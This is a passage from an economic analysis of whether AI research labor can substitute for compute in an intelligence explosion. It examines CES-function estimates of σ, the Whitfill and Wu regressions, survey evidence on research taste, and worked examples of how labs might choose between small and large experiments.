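They thought 417 was too high and settled on 25, based mostly on surveys. The five interviewees showed a similar pattern. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5, but their estimates of the separate savings multiplied to about 14.

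The savings probably overlap. A lab can't save compute by stopping an experiment early if better judgment has already led it to skip that experiment. Weaker AI systems will also have found some of the gains, the easy ones, before AI can do all the research. Partly for that reason, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses cautious figures for the effect of 900 times the labor. It assumes software would improve 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

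### Faster and smarter researchers

Economists estimate σ from what happens when a company has more workers. Davidson expects a bigger effect in AI research, because AI researchers would also be faster and smarter.

Thinking faster without more compute speeds up research by less than the same factor, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22% of its current rate, so research overall would go about 7 times as fast. They based this partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that figure to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more compute.

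The effect of intelligence depends on what it improves. If a smarter researcher is merely worth several ordinary ones, intelligence just increases L in the CES function, and the ceiling on progress stays where it was. But better judgment might also make each experiment q times as informative. That has the same effect as q times the compute, so the ceiling becomes

maximum effort = q × γ^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7, and it rises to 17 if q is 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland think of judgment roughly this way. They call it research taste and describe it as how fast a researcher learns from experiments, so someone with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experimental resources for the same progress.

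The main evidence on the value of better researchers is a small survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was a factor of 6.25, higher than the 4 Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. For the choice of experiments alone, the median was 3.25.

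These are guesses from eight people whom the forecasters knew personally. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the result as applying to a fixed compute budget, but their paraphrase of the question doesn't mention compute, so some respondents may have imagined that the better researchers would have more of it. Star researchers may also look better than they are because labs give them more chips. Companies already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that replacing today's mix of researchers with the best would speed up research only about 2.5 times.

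The survey also can't show how much AI systems would gain by becoming better than any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect large further gains because they see no sign of diminishing returns among the best human researchers. If they are right, a lot depends on whether AI systems acquire good research judgment, since a million copies with ordinary judgment wouldn't have the same effect.

### Evidence from other industries

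Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research, for several reasons. The estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labor by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient.

This makes the skeptics' estimate less reliable, but doesn't show that the true value is higher. Labor could also become a worse substitute for compute at extreme ratios, once a lab has used up all the easy ways to save compute. Davidson's own range for ρ relies on the same function over the same enormous span.

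Factories also have fewer ways to use extra thought. Davidson gives the example of a washing-machine factory, which has much less to gain than an AI lab from optimizing every part of its process and has no equivalent of a small experiment that predicts the result of a large one.

Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ when they measure over longer periods, and the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which ρ is 0, describes long-run growth well. In 2003, Charles Jones suggested that a company that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first because it has too few machines, but over the years it invents ways of working that suit the new balance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize a lab within days or weeks, so σ would reach its long-run value almost immediately.

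However, reorganizing research also requires compute. A lab that wants to replace large runs with a new kind of small run must first check that the small runs predict the results of the large ones, and checking requires some large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the adjustment could take much longer than weeks.

Davidson also thinks a lab could choose whichever kind of research needs the least compute. There may be several routes to better AI, and a lab needs only one that works, whereas the CES function assumes that the scarcest input limits progress. A lab could improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, or it could fine-tune existing models. One interviewee said that a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. Eth and Davidson even suggest that the field could move away from training models and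 design AI systems by hand. For decades, methods that used a lot of compute beat those that relied on human expertise, but Eth and Davidson think this may have happened because compute grew much faster than labor.

This argument works only if research that needs little compute can produce enough progress. Forethought acknowledges that improvements added after a model's main training may bring sharply diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. A lab that chooses research because it needs little compute also risks overlooking the best approach, which might take a lot of compute to test.

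### Replacing an experiment with pure thought

In principle, labor could replace compute completely. Enough AI researchers could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and get the result of an experiment without running it. Davidson, who thinks the idea came from Greenblatt, concludes that a negative ρ can't be right in the limit of infinite labor.

In practice, this would waste compute, because AI researchers run on chips too. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations to write each token (a word or part of a word). If it needs ten tokens to multiply two numbers, it uses about 2 trillion operations to do what a chip can do in one. Thinking saves compute when a researcher can predict the result without doing all the arithmetic, but the thought experiment doesn't show how often that is possible.

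### More efficient algorithms allow more experiments

Davidson disputes the assumption behind the ceiling on progress, which is that a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Eth and Davidson give the example of algorithms so efficient that a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3. Every researcher with a laptop could then run experiments on models of that capability. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

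More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more AI researchers. If the gain is the same for both, doubling efficiency doubles K and L together, and in the CES function

F(2K, 2L) = 2 × F(K, L).

Research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and it has no ceiling because neither labor nor compute stays fixed. In the equation for ideas getting harder to find, progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, even if labor is a poor substitute for compute.

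A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter. As algorithms improve, the lab's best models improve too, and experiments on models as weak as GPT-3 become less informative. If a useful experiment always needs, say, 1% of the lab's compute, it can never run more than a hundred at once. Eth and Davidson concede that this could happen.

Davidson replies that labs may learn to extrapolate from runs that use a shrinking share of their compute. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade as the number of such experiments fell, and it does not seem to have.

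The historical reply is weaker than it looks because labor grew over the same period. Suppose labor and near-frontier experiments were in balance ten years ago, with equal weights, and that useful labor has since grown tenfold while the number of experiments has halved. Even at ρ = −0.4, research effort would have risen by nearly half. Steady progress is therefore compatible with the skeptics' view, although this small increase would have had to offset ten years of ideas getting harder to find.

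How far small experiments remain useful has a large effect on the forecast, even if σ is 1. When better algorithms increase only the number of AI researchers, a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 − γ percent instead of 1%. Progress then accelerates only if

r × (1 − γ) > 1.

With equal weights, r has to be above 2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Eth and Davidson also lower their estimate of r from a range of 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed hardware.

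Another reason fixed hardware could slow progress is that a lab with the same chips every year would lose a source of improvements. In the past, each new generation of larger computers let researchers find algorithms that work only at that size, and some of these were probably easy to find.

### Davidson's range for ρ

Davidson arrives at the range of −0.2 to 0 for ρ by judging what maximum speedup is plausible. With equal weights, a ρ below −0.3 would mean that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold, which Davidson finds implausible. A ρ below −0.2 would put the maximum speedup below about 30 times, which Davidson finds somewhat implausible. Davidson bases these judgments on thinking through the possible savings and discussing them with AI researchers.

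The range is therefore Davidson's opinion about those savings in another form, and shouldn't count as additional evidence. It also depends on the equal weights. If compute had a weight of 0.75, a limit of 30 would correspond to a ρ of about −0.08.

Within this range, Davidson expects compute to make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table shows research effort relative to today, with compute fixed and equal weights.

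| Labor | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 66 | 316 |

The exact value of ρ hardly matters if labor increases tenfold, but it makes a threefold difference if labor increases a thousandfold. The bottleneck would therefore appear somewhat earlier than Davidson suggests, although progress would still be ten times as fast as today.

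AI had not increased research labor by nearly that much in early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites two estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output: an average of 4 from an April survey of Anthropic staff, and a private estimate of 1.7 by Greenblatt. With four times the labor, research effort would be 2.0 times today's at ρ = 0, 1.9 times at ρ = −0.2 and 1.8 times at the skeptics' −0.4. Nobody could measure the pace of research accurately enough to tell these three results apart.

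The differences become clearer with 900 times the labor, as in the interviews. Forethought's later paper assumes σ = 1. It counts a 30-fold increase in the number of researchers as only about 8-fold, because they duplicate some of each other's work, but it counts a 30-fold increase in thinking speed in full. Useful labor then rises about 230-fold, and progress speeds up 15-fold. The same calculation gives a 7.5-fold speed-up at ρ = −0.2 and a 4.3-fold speed-up at ρ = −0.4. Even the skeptics' value allows a large initial speed-up, but little further speed-up after that.

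Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI systems could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Effective training compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the whole gain would have to come from better algorithms.

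## How abundant labor changes which ideas a lab tests

The CES function gives a lab's total research effort but not which ideas the lab tests. With abundant labor, a lab could make fast progress by running thousands of small tests and never try an idea that needs a near-frontier experiment. At any finite σ, abundant labor makes compute more valuable relative to labor, so a lab has more reason to test ideas that need little compute. But labor can also reduce the compute a test needs, which may help compute-heavy ideas more than others.

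### A lab with 100 units of compute

In this invented example, a lab has 100 units of experiment compute. Each small test uses 1 unit and has an expected gain of 1. The lab could also run one large test, which uses 60 units, takes little labor and has an expected gain of 30. The small tests have twice the expected gain per unit of compute.

While labor is scarce, the researchers can prepare only 40 small tests. That leaves 60 units of compute with no other use, so the lab also runs the large test, for a total gain of 70. Once the lab has AI researchers who can prepare any number of small tests, it drops the large test and runs 100 small ones, which use all the compute and bring a gain of 100. The large test would still bring a gain of 30, but it would displace 60 small tests that together bring a gain of 60.

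Now suppose the AI researchers also find a way to run the large test with 20 units. The lab brings it back alongside 80 small tests, for a total gain of 110. The break-even point is 30 units, because that much compute could instead run 30 small tests, which together gain as much as the large one. If labor also halves the compute each small test needs, those 30 tests take 15 units, and the break-even point falls to 15. The lab then drops the large test again, because it still needs 20.

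| | Small tests | Large test | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce labor | 40 | runs, 60 units | 70 |
| Abundant labor | 100 | dropped | 100 |
| Large test cut to 20 units | 80 | runs, 20 units | 110 |
| Small tests also cut to half a unit | 200 | dropped | 200 |

In general, a lab with plenty of small tests to run should run the large one only if

saving factor on the large test ÷ saving factor on small tests > small test's score ÷ large test's score.

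Each score is a test's expected gain per unit of compute before any savings, and a saving factor of 3 means that a test needs a third of the compute. The large test scores 0.5 and the alternative scores 1, so the large test becomes the better use of compute only if its saving factor is more than twice the alternative's. If the factors are equal, the large test still gains half as much per unit of compute.

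### Where labor saves the most compute

Abundant labor may make more difference to smaller experiments than to large ones. A week of planning that cuts a test's compute by 10% saves $10 million on a $100 million run but only $80,000 on an $800,000 one, so labs have presumably given their largest runs the most attention already. Smaller experiments, as Kokotajlo and Lifland noted, often run overnight with nobody watching.

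Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives evidence of compute savings on small tests. The AI company did 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. In 42 runs, the model discovered that repeating a training recipe from the same random starting point gives nearly the same result each time. It could then detect smaller differences between two recipes, for the same compute, by running both from the same starting point.

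Researchers can save compute on a large test, but not on a small one, by doing a much smaller run and extrapolating. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments formula, x, the factor for extrapolation, triples when a test gives the same information with 20 units of compute instead of 60. They mostly assume that x is fixed, in which case the large test could need less compute only through other savings, such as better code or fewer mistakes.

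### Two labs with the same σ

Because σ describes a lab's research as a whole, it can't show whether the savings came from small tests or large ones.

Suppose abundant labor at one lab cuts the compute for the large test to 20 units, for a total gain of 110. At another lab, the large test still takes 60 units, but labor cuts the compute for each small test by about 9%, so the lab can run 110 of them. Both labs have the same labor, compute and total gain, so an economist who had only those figures would estimate the same σ for both, even though only the first runs the large test.

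Among the ways to save compute raised in Forethought's interviews, running smaller experiments lets labs keep testing compute-heavy ideas, while favoring improvements that need no large experiments means setting those ideas aside. Both make labor a better substitute for compute. Davidson's argument that labs will use whichever kind of research is least limited by compute also leaves open whether they keep testing compute-heavy ideas. If he is right, σ could be high partly because labs have stopped testing them.

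### When dropping the large test is a mistake

In the example, dropping the large test raises the lab's total gain from 70 to 100, so the lab is right to drop it. But if the lab has underestimated the large test's value, the decision shows a bias toward ideas that take little compute to test.

Suppose the large test's expected gain is really 75, because a success would open up further improvements that the lab didn't count. When labor was scarce, this mistake did no harm, because the lab ran the test anyway, for a true total of 115. With abundant labor, the lab drops the test and gets 100, so the extra researchers have left it worse off. It also no longer runs the tests that would reveal the mistake.

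Past progress suggests that such mistakes could be serious. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. Over four years, those rates compound to a 39-fold gain at frontier scale and a 5-fold gain at small scale. A lab that judged ideas by their effect on small models would have missed much of their value. They add that labs may have found algorithms that help more at large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed stock of chips, a lab might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent, and testing mostly small ideas would then be less of a mistake.

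The lab can also overestimate the gains from its small tests, especially when it runs many of them and some look good by luck. METR (2026) had AI agents work on the main NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to achieve the shortest training time on eight H100 chips. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made gains of about 1% and 1.5% that held up when remeasured. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 50% and 60% of those gains, respectively, were worth adopting, because the rest came from brittle tricks. In the example, if only half the gain from each small test were real, 100 small tests would bring a total gain of 50, the same as 40 small tests and the large one.

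The speedrun also shows how spending changes when labor becomes cheap. METR interviewed two leading human contributors, who spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, or $3,600 of labor per improvement at METR's assumed wage. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their contributions. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." When agents did the work, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks the agents ran experiments wastefully because they had constant access to 32 chips, so the exact share is not very informative.

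The agents mostly tried easy ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs." Scarce compute probably doesn't explain this. A full training run in the speedrun takes less than two minutes, so testing a bold change to the architecture takes about as much compute as testing a new setting. The agents' own limits are a likelier cause, although METR had the impression that the agents became slightly more ambitious when they could run experiments in parallel.

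### When small tests run out of easy gains

In practice, a lab finds the best small improvements first, so later small tests gain less than the equal gains assumed so far. METR found that each doubling of spending by the newer agents brought a roughly constant gain, so the second $1,000 brought about as much gain as the next $2,000.

Suppose the first 40 small tests in the example gain 1 each, and each doubling of their number after that adds 20 to the total. A hundred small tests now gain about 66, while 40 small tests and the large one gain 70, so the lab runs the large test even if it still needs the original 60 units.

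When gains diminish, running small tests with fewer units no longer leads the lab to drop the large test. If each small test uses half a unit, the lab can run 200 small tests for a gain of 86, or 80 small tests and the large one for a gain of 90. The large test always displaces 60% of the small tests, and because each doubling of their number adds the same gain, the lab always loses the same amount. The large test is worth running if it takes less than about 65 units, compared with 15 when the gains didn't diminish.

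*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) works out when to switch from an easy source of improvements to a harder one. In their model, AI agents find the easier improvements quickly but can't find the rest, while people can find any improvement, but more slowly. The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar spent on them buys no more improvement than a dollar spent on people, and then to spend only on people.

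The same mathematics applies to small and large tests if small tests can reveal only some improvements. Let s be the share they can reveal, and let r be how many times as fast they find those improvements, per unit of compute, as large tests do. The lab should switch to large tests when the fraction of these easier improvements still to be found has fallen to

(1 − s) ÷ [s × (r − 1)].

If s is one half and r is 10, this is one ninth, so the lab should switch once small tests have found 89% of what they can. If labor then makes small tests twice as productive, r is 20 and the lab should continue until they have found 95%. But reaching 95% now takes a third less compute than reaching 89% did before, so the lab moves on to large tests sooner.

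Small tests therefore stay worthwhile for longer when more easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty describe an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on a small language model. In two days it tried about 700 changes, testing each with a roughly five-minute training run on one chip, and about 20 of them helped. Together they made training about 11% faster, even though Karpathy had already tuned the model by hand. Cunningham and Shetty expect fewer such gains in pretraining, the main stage of training, where it is expensive to learn whether a change works at scale. A major discovery can also create new easy improvements, a possibility their model leaves out.

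Even a large supply of easy improvements may be confined to one part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes, where total compute is the sum of what each uses and AI improves only one. If each starts with half the compute, making one ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in running finished models efficiently, and less with architectures. Eventually the lab would have to work on the architecture to make further progress.

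### Choosing the right large test

Better forecasts raise the expected gain from a large test without changing how much compute it needs. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies face many plausible research directions. Suppose the lab has five candidates for its large test. One would bring a gain of 150 and the others nothing, so a random pick has an expected gain of 30. The large test uses 60 units of compute, which would bring a gain of 60 if used for small tests with constant gains. The large test is therefore worthwhile if the lab can pick the right candidate more than 40% of the time.

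Forecasts are likely to help large tests more than small ones, because forecasting also uses compute. Suppose AI researchers use 2 units of compute to study the five candidates carefully, which raises the chance of picking the right one to 45%. The lab can then run 38 small tests and the large one for an expected total of 105.5, compared with 100 from small tests alone. The same study would not be worthwhile for a small test, because running the test itself takes only 1 unit.

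The value of this study depends on whether ideas have anything in common. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (Cunningham, 2025) compares research to a search across a landscape. If the landscape is random, the result of testing one idea doesn't help predict the next, so AI can't reduce the need for tests. If the landscape has some underlying structure, AI could help a great deal. In the example, if the landscape were random, the chance of picking the right candidate would stay at 20%, and the lab would have wasted 2 units on the study.

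The agents in Prime Intellect's runs had some success with forecasts of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro tested several versions of a training method in a small simulation on a CPU, and gave the method low priority before spending any GPU time on it. Kimi K3 used a simulation to improve one step of the training method. The new version looked almost perfect in the simulation, but the model trained with it was slightly worse.

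### When thinking and experiments share the same chips

The example assumed that labor used no compute except for the forecast, but a lab with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between AI researchers and experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves this division to future research. In that model, when AI systems learn to do more research tasks, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less compute for each. Experiments would also need some of those chips.

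The CES function gives the best division for a lab whose AI systems do all the thinking. Let K be experiment compute, I the inference compute for AI researchers, and a the amount of thinking each chip does, so that labor is L = a × I. The lab should move chips from one use to the other until an extra chip adds the same amount to both:

γ × K^(ρ−1) = (1 − γ) × a^ρ × I^(ρ−1).

In terms of σ, this rearranges to

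I/K = [(1 − γ)/γ]^σ × a^(σ−1).

With equal weights, the first factor is 1 and the result depends only on a and σ.

| Thinking per chip (a) | Thinking's share of chips, σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 50% | 97% |
| 100 | 32% | 50% | 99.9% |

When each chip can do more thinking, assigning a chip to AI researchers becomes more productive, but the lab also needs fewer chips for the same amount of thinking. If σ is below 1, the second effect is stronger and the lab moves chips to experiments, while if σ is above 1, the first is stronger and the lab moves chips to AI researchers. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for thinking and for experiments by the same factor, the lab's split of chips between them doesn't change.

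Perhaps surprisingly, abundant labor leaves more room for large tests when σ is low than when it is high. Suppose the lab has 100 chips and a large test needs 60 of them. At the start it has 50 for experiments, too few for the large test. When a rises to 100, experiments get 68 chips at σ = 0.83, and the large test fits. At σ = 2.58, the value that favors the optimists, experiments get less than a tenth of one chip. The lab still does far better at the higher σ, with 65 times its original research effort compared with 6.5 times. But it can then evaluate ideas that need large tests only if thought alone can settle them. AI research seems unlikely to work with almost no experiments, which is a reason to doubt that σ stays at 2.58 over so wide a range.

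Shifting chips to experiments also raises the ceiling on progress when σ is below 1. As AI researchers get more thinking from each chip, they need a smaller share of the pool, which leaves nearly all of it for experiments. If the split starts out even, experiment compute can almost double, so at σ = 0.83 the ceiling rises from 32 times the original effort to 64.

Because human researchers supply labor without using chips, the best share of chips for AI researchers can rise before it falls, even when σ is below 1. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and a staff who do as much thinking as 100 chips would at a = 1. When a = 1, the lab should use all its chips for experiments. With σ = 0.83, the best share for AI researchers rises to about 35% when a reaches 10, then falls to 31% at 100 and 24% at 1,000. Rapid growth from a low base is therefore compatible with σ above or below 1. This includes the growth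 OpenAI reported in coding inference's share of its research compute, which rose 100-fold in six months.

How labs divide their chips between thinking and experiments would be better evidence about σ once AI systems did most of the thinking. For example, if thinking per chip rose tenfold and the ratio of thinking chips to experiment chips fell by about a third, σ would be about 0.83. Outsiders can't make this calculation yet because labs publish too little about this division.

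## Estimates of how far labor can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies' own behavior, and nobody seems to have published another since. They looked at how four companies divided their research between human staff and chips: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023. Their dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The years they list add up to 25, so there are evidently two more that they don't mention.)

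One study's estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, was 2.58 with computing power counted in the ordinary way, which would make labor a good substitute for compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, which would make labor no substitute at all.

### Inferring σ from prices

The method assumes that companies try to get their research done as cheaply as possible. When chips become cheaper relative to staff, such a company uses more compute per employee, and how much more depends on σ. Let K be research compute, H the number of human staff, w the cost of an employee and r the price of a unit of compute. The CES function then gives

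ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant.

Suppose chips become ten times cheaper and wages stay the same. If a company's elasticity of substitution between compute and labor (σ) is 1, it will use ten times as much compute per employee, so compute's share of its budget won't change. With σ = 0.5 it will use only about three times as much, and compute's share will fall. With σ = 2 it will use a hundred times as much, and compute's share will rise.

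Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation as a regression, with a separate constant for each company so that a lab that always used a lot of compute wouldn't distort the result. The estimate is 2.58 because compute per employee rose much faster than chips became cheaper. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for the guesswork in their data. Even with the larger error, the 95% range is about 1.3 to 3.9, which is entirely above 1.

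Their other version assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, which get bigger as the lab's models do. The price of an experiment then depends on the size of the largest training runs as well as on the price of chips. With T for training compute, the equation becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant.

Adding only the variable T to the regression lowers the coefficient on relative prices, which estimates σ, from 2.58 to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the guesswork included. With the larger error, the 95% range extends up to about 0.7. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab also ran more near-frontier experiments.

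### Why one control variable reverses the answer

A hypothetical lab shows how the same history can support both results. Over several years, chips become ten times cheaper and wages don't change. The lab's largest training run and its research compute each grow 1,000-fold, and its staff triples.

Raw compute has become ten times cheaper relative to labor, and the lab uses 333 times as much of it per employee. Dividing ln 333 by ln 10 gives a σ of about 2.5.

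σ can also be estimated from the number of experiments. A full-size run now takes 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much as before. The lab can still afford the same number of these runs because its research compute has grown as fast as its training compute. But its staff has tripled, so the number of runs per employee has fallen to a third. Dividing ln 3, for the fall in runs per employee, by ln 100, for the rise in price, gives a σ of about 0.24.

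In both calculations, the lab spends 100 times as much on research compute as it once did and three times as much on staff. If compute is the input that matters, the lab has spent a growing share of its budget on something that was getting cheaper, as companies do when they can substitute it for other inputs. If experiments are what matters, the growing share went to something that was getting more expensive, as companies do when they can't manage without it. Prices and quantities alone can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

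Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions in their paper, though they note that the data for raw compute are better. In an online discussion, they said that if they had to choose, they would pick near-frontier experiments, because adding training compute to the regression changed the coefficient on prices, which shouldn't happen if raw compute were the right input. They conceded that this argument is "far from airtight", since adding a variable can make an estimate worse when both versions are wrong.

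### Research compute as a constant third of training compute

The biggest weakness is the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu applied the one-third ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024 to every company in every year, so K always equals T/3. This affects what both regressions measure.

In the raw version, "research compute per employee" is just training compute per employee divided by three. AI companies have scaled up training for many reasons besides cheaper chips, including that larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them. A regression on prices alone attributes all of this growth to prices, which probably makes the estimate of σ too high.

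The problem is worse for near-frontier experiments. Their number is x × (K/T), which comes to x/3 for every company in every year if x is fixed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, and moving it all to one side leaves

ln H = σ × ln T − σ × ln(w/r) + constant.

The regression therefore explains the number of staff using training compute and relative prices. Whitfill and Wu take σ from the price term, so their −0.10 means only that, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed about as many people whether labor was cheap or expensive relative to chips. This result describes hiring and contains no information about how many experiments the companies ran. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of experiments as constant. The regression's fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is less impressive than it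 looks because training compute is on both sides.

Both estimates would change if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over the decade. The table shows the effect for the hypothetical lab, whose training compute grew 1,000-fold.

| Growth in research compute | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.5 | 0.2 |
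| 10,000-fold | 3.5 | −0.3 |

In the first row, spending on compute grew no faster than spending on staff, so the budget shows no change that the two versions would explain differently. In the last row, the lab runs more experiments per employee even though each experiment has become much more expensive. No value of σ can explain that, so something other than prices must have driven the change.

The ratio also looks wrong for 2024 itself, since Epoch AI's later figures suggest that OpenAI spent several times as much on experiments as on final training runs. In the online discussion, a commenter calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, although the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error is harmless as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. For example, if every figure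 is too low by the same factor, the error changes only the constant. They added that the gap should still make people less confident in the estimates.

The reply is correct, but it requires the error to be unrelated to chip prices, and that condition is hard to meet. Chips became cheaper throughout the period, so any steady drift in the ratio would make the error correlate with prices. Anthropic wants labs to publish compute-allocation figures. Several years of these figures would show how far the ratio drifts from now on, but they wouldn't correct the data for the past decade.

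### Staff, wages and chip prices

The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include all of a company's employees. This wouldn't distort the estimates if researchers had always been the same fraction of staff, but they probably weren't at OpenAI, which needed many more people for products and sales after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If the invented lab's research staff had only doubled while its total staff tripled, the correct values of σ would be 2.7 and 0.15 instead of 2.5 and 0.24. Better headcounts might therefore move the two results further apart.

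Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. They took chip prices from the rental prices of each company's cloud provider and guessed which chips the company used each year. They then repeated the analysis in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

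| Version | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

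Leaving out 2024, in case AI systems had already begun to do some of the research, made little difference. The DeepMind result suggests that guesses about wages aren't the main problem, since DeepMind's wage data are the best in the dataset.

They describe all of these results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for near-frontier experiments but not for raw compute. The estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1, so the inputs could easily have been complements in those years. The result with adjusted prices is below 1 and is the only one in the table within Davidson's range, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1.

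The price adjustment seems to come from the online discussion, where a commenter pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper, and re-estimated σ assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months.

But if better algorithms make compute cheaper, they also give each employee more of it, and the paper describes adjusting only the prices. Suppose the invented lab's algorithms became 100 times as efficient. Adjusting the price alone lowers its σ from 2.5 to 0.84, while adjusting the quantity as well gives 1.5. With both adjustments, this lab's σ would move closer to 1 but never fall below it, however large the efficiency gain. The 0.89 estimate is therefore weak evidence that labor and raw compute are complements.

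Wages and compute use may also rise together for some other reason. If researchers learn to make better use of chips, for instance, labs will pay more for researchers and give each of them more compute. In a regression, this would look like substitution. Whitfill and Wu therefore used the local wage for skilled workers as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects the price of labor but shouldn't otherwise affect how a lab does research. The results hardly changed.

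That is only mildly reassuring, because local wages probably rose over the same years in which chips became cheaper and labs scaled up, so the instrument may share the trend that confounds the estimate. The instrument also predicts relative prices rather weakly in the near-frontier version. Its F-statistic, which measures that strength, is 9.9, and economists usually want at least 10.

### Whether labs spend efficiently

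All of these estimates assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, but one commenter in the discussion doubted that they do. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice the researchers but only 1.18 times the output from twice the chips, although it spends far more on chips. On those guesses, and with σ = 1, the company's spending was out of proportion to the benefits by a factor of nine.

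Whitfill and Wu answered that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a much more even split than the commenter had assumed. With those figures, the factor of nine becomes about 3.5. But they accepted the general point that list prices and wages don't capture what a lab actually pays. A lab that grows very fast may spend heavily to find and absorb new people, and it may get its chips at a bulk discount. If these gaps changed over the decade, they would bias the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu suggested adding earlier headcounts to the regression as one remedy.

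Spending data from before 2025 also can't show how well faster or smarter labor replaces compute, because labs could hire more people but couldn't hire people who think 30 times as fast.

### The manufacturing estimate

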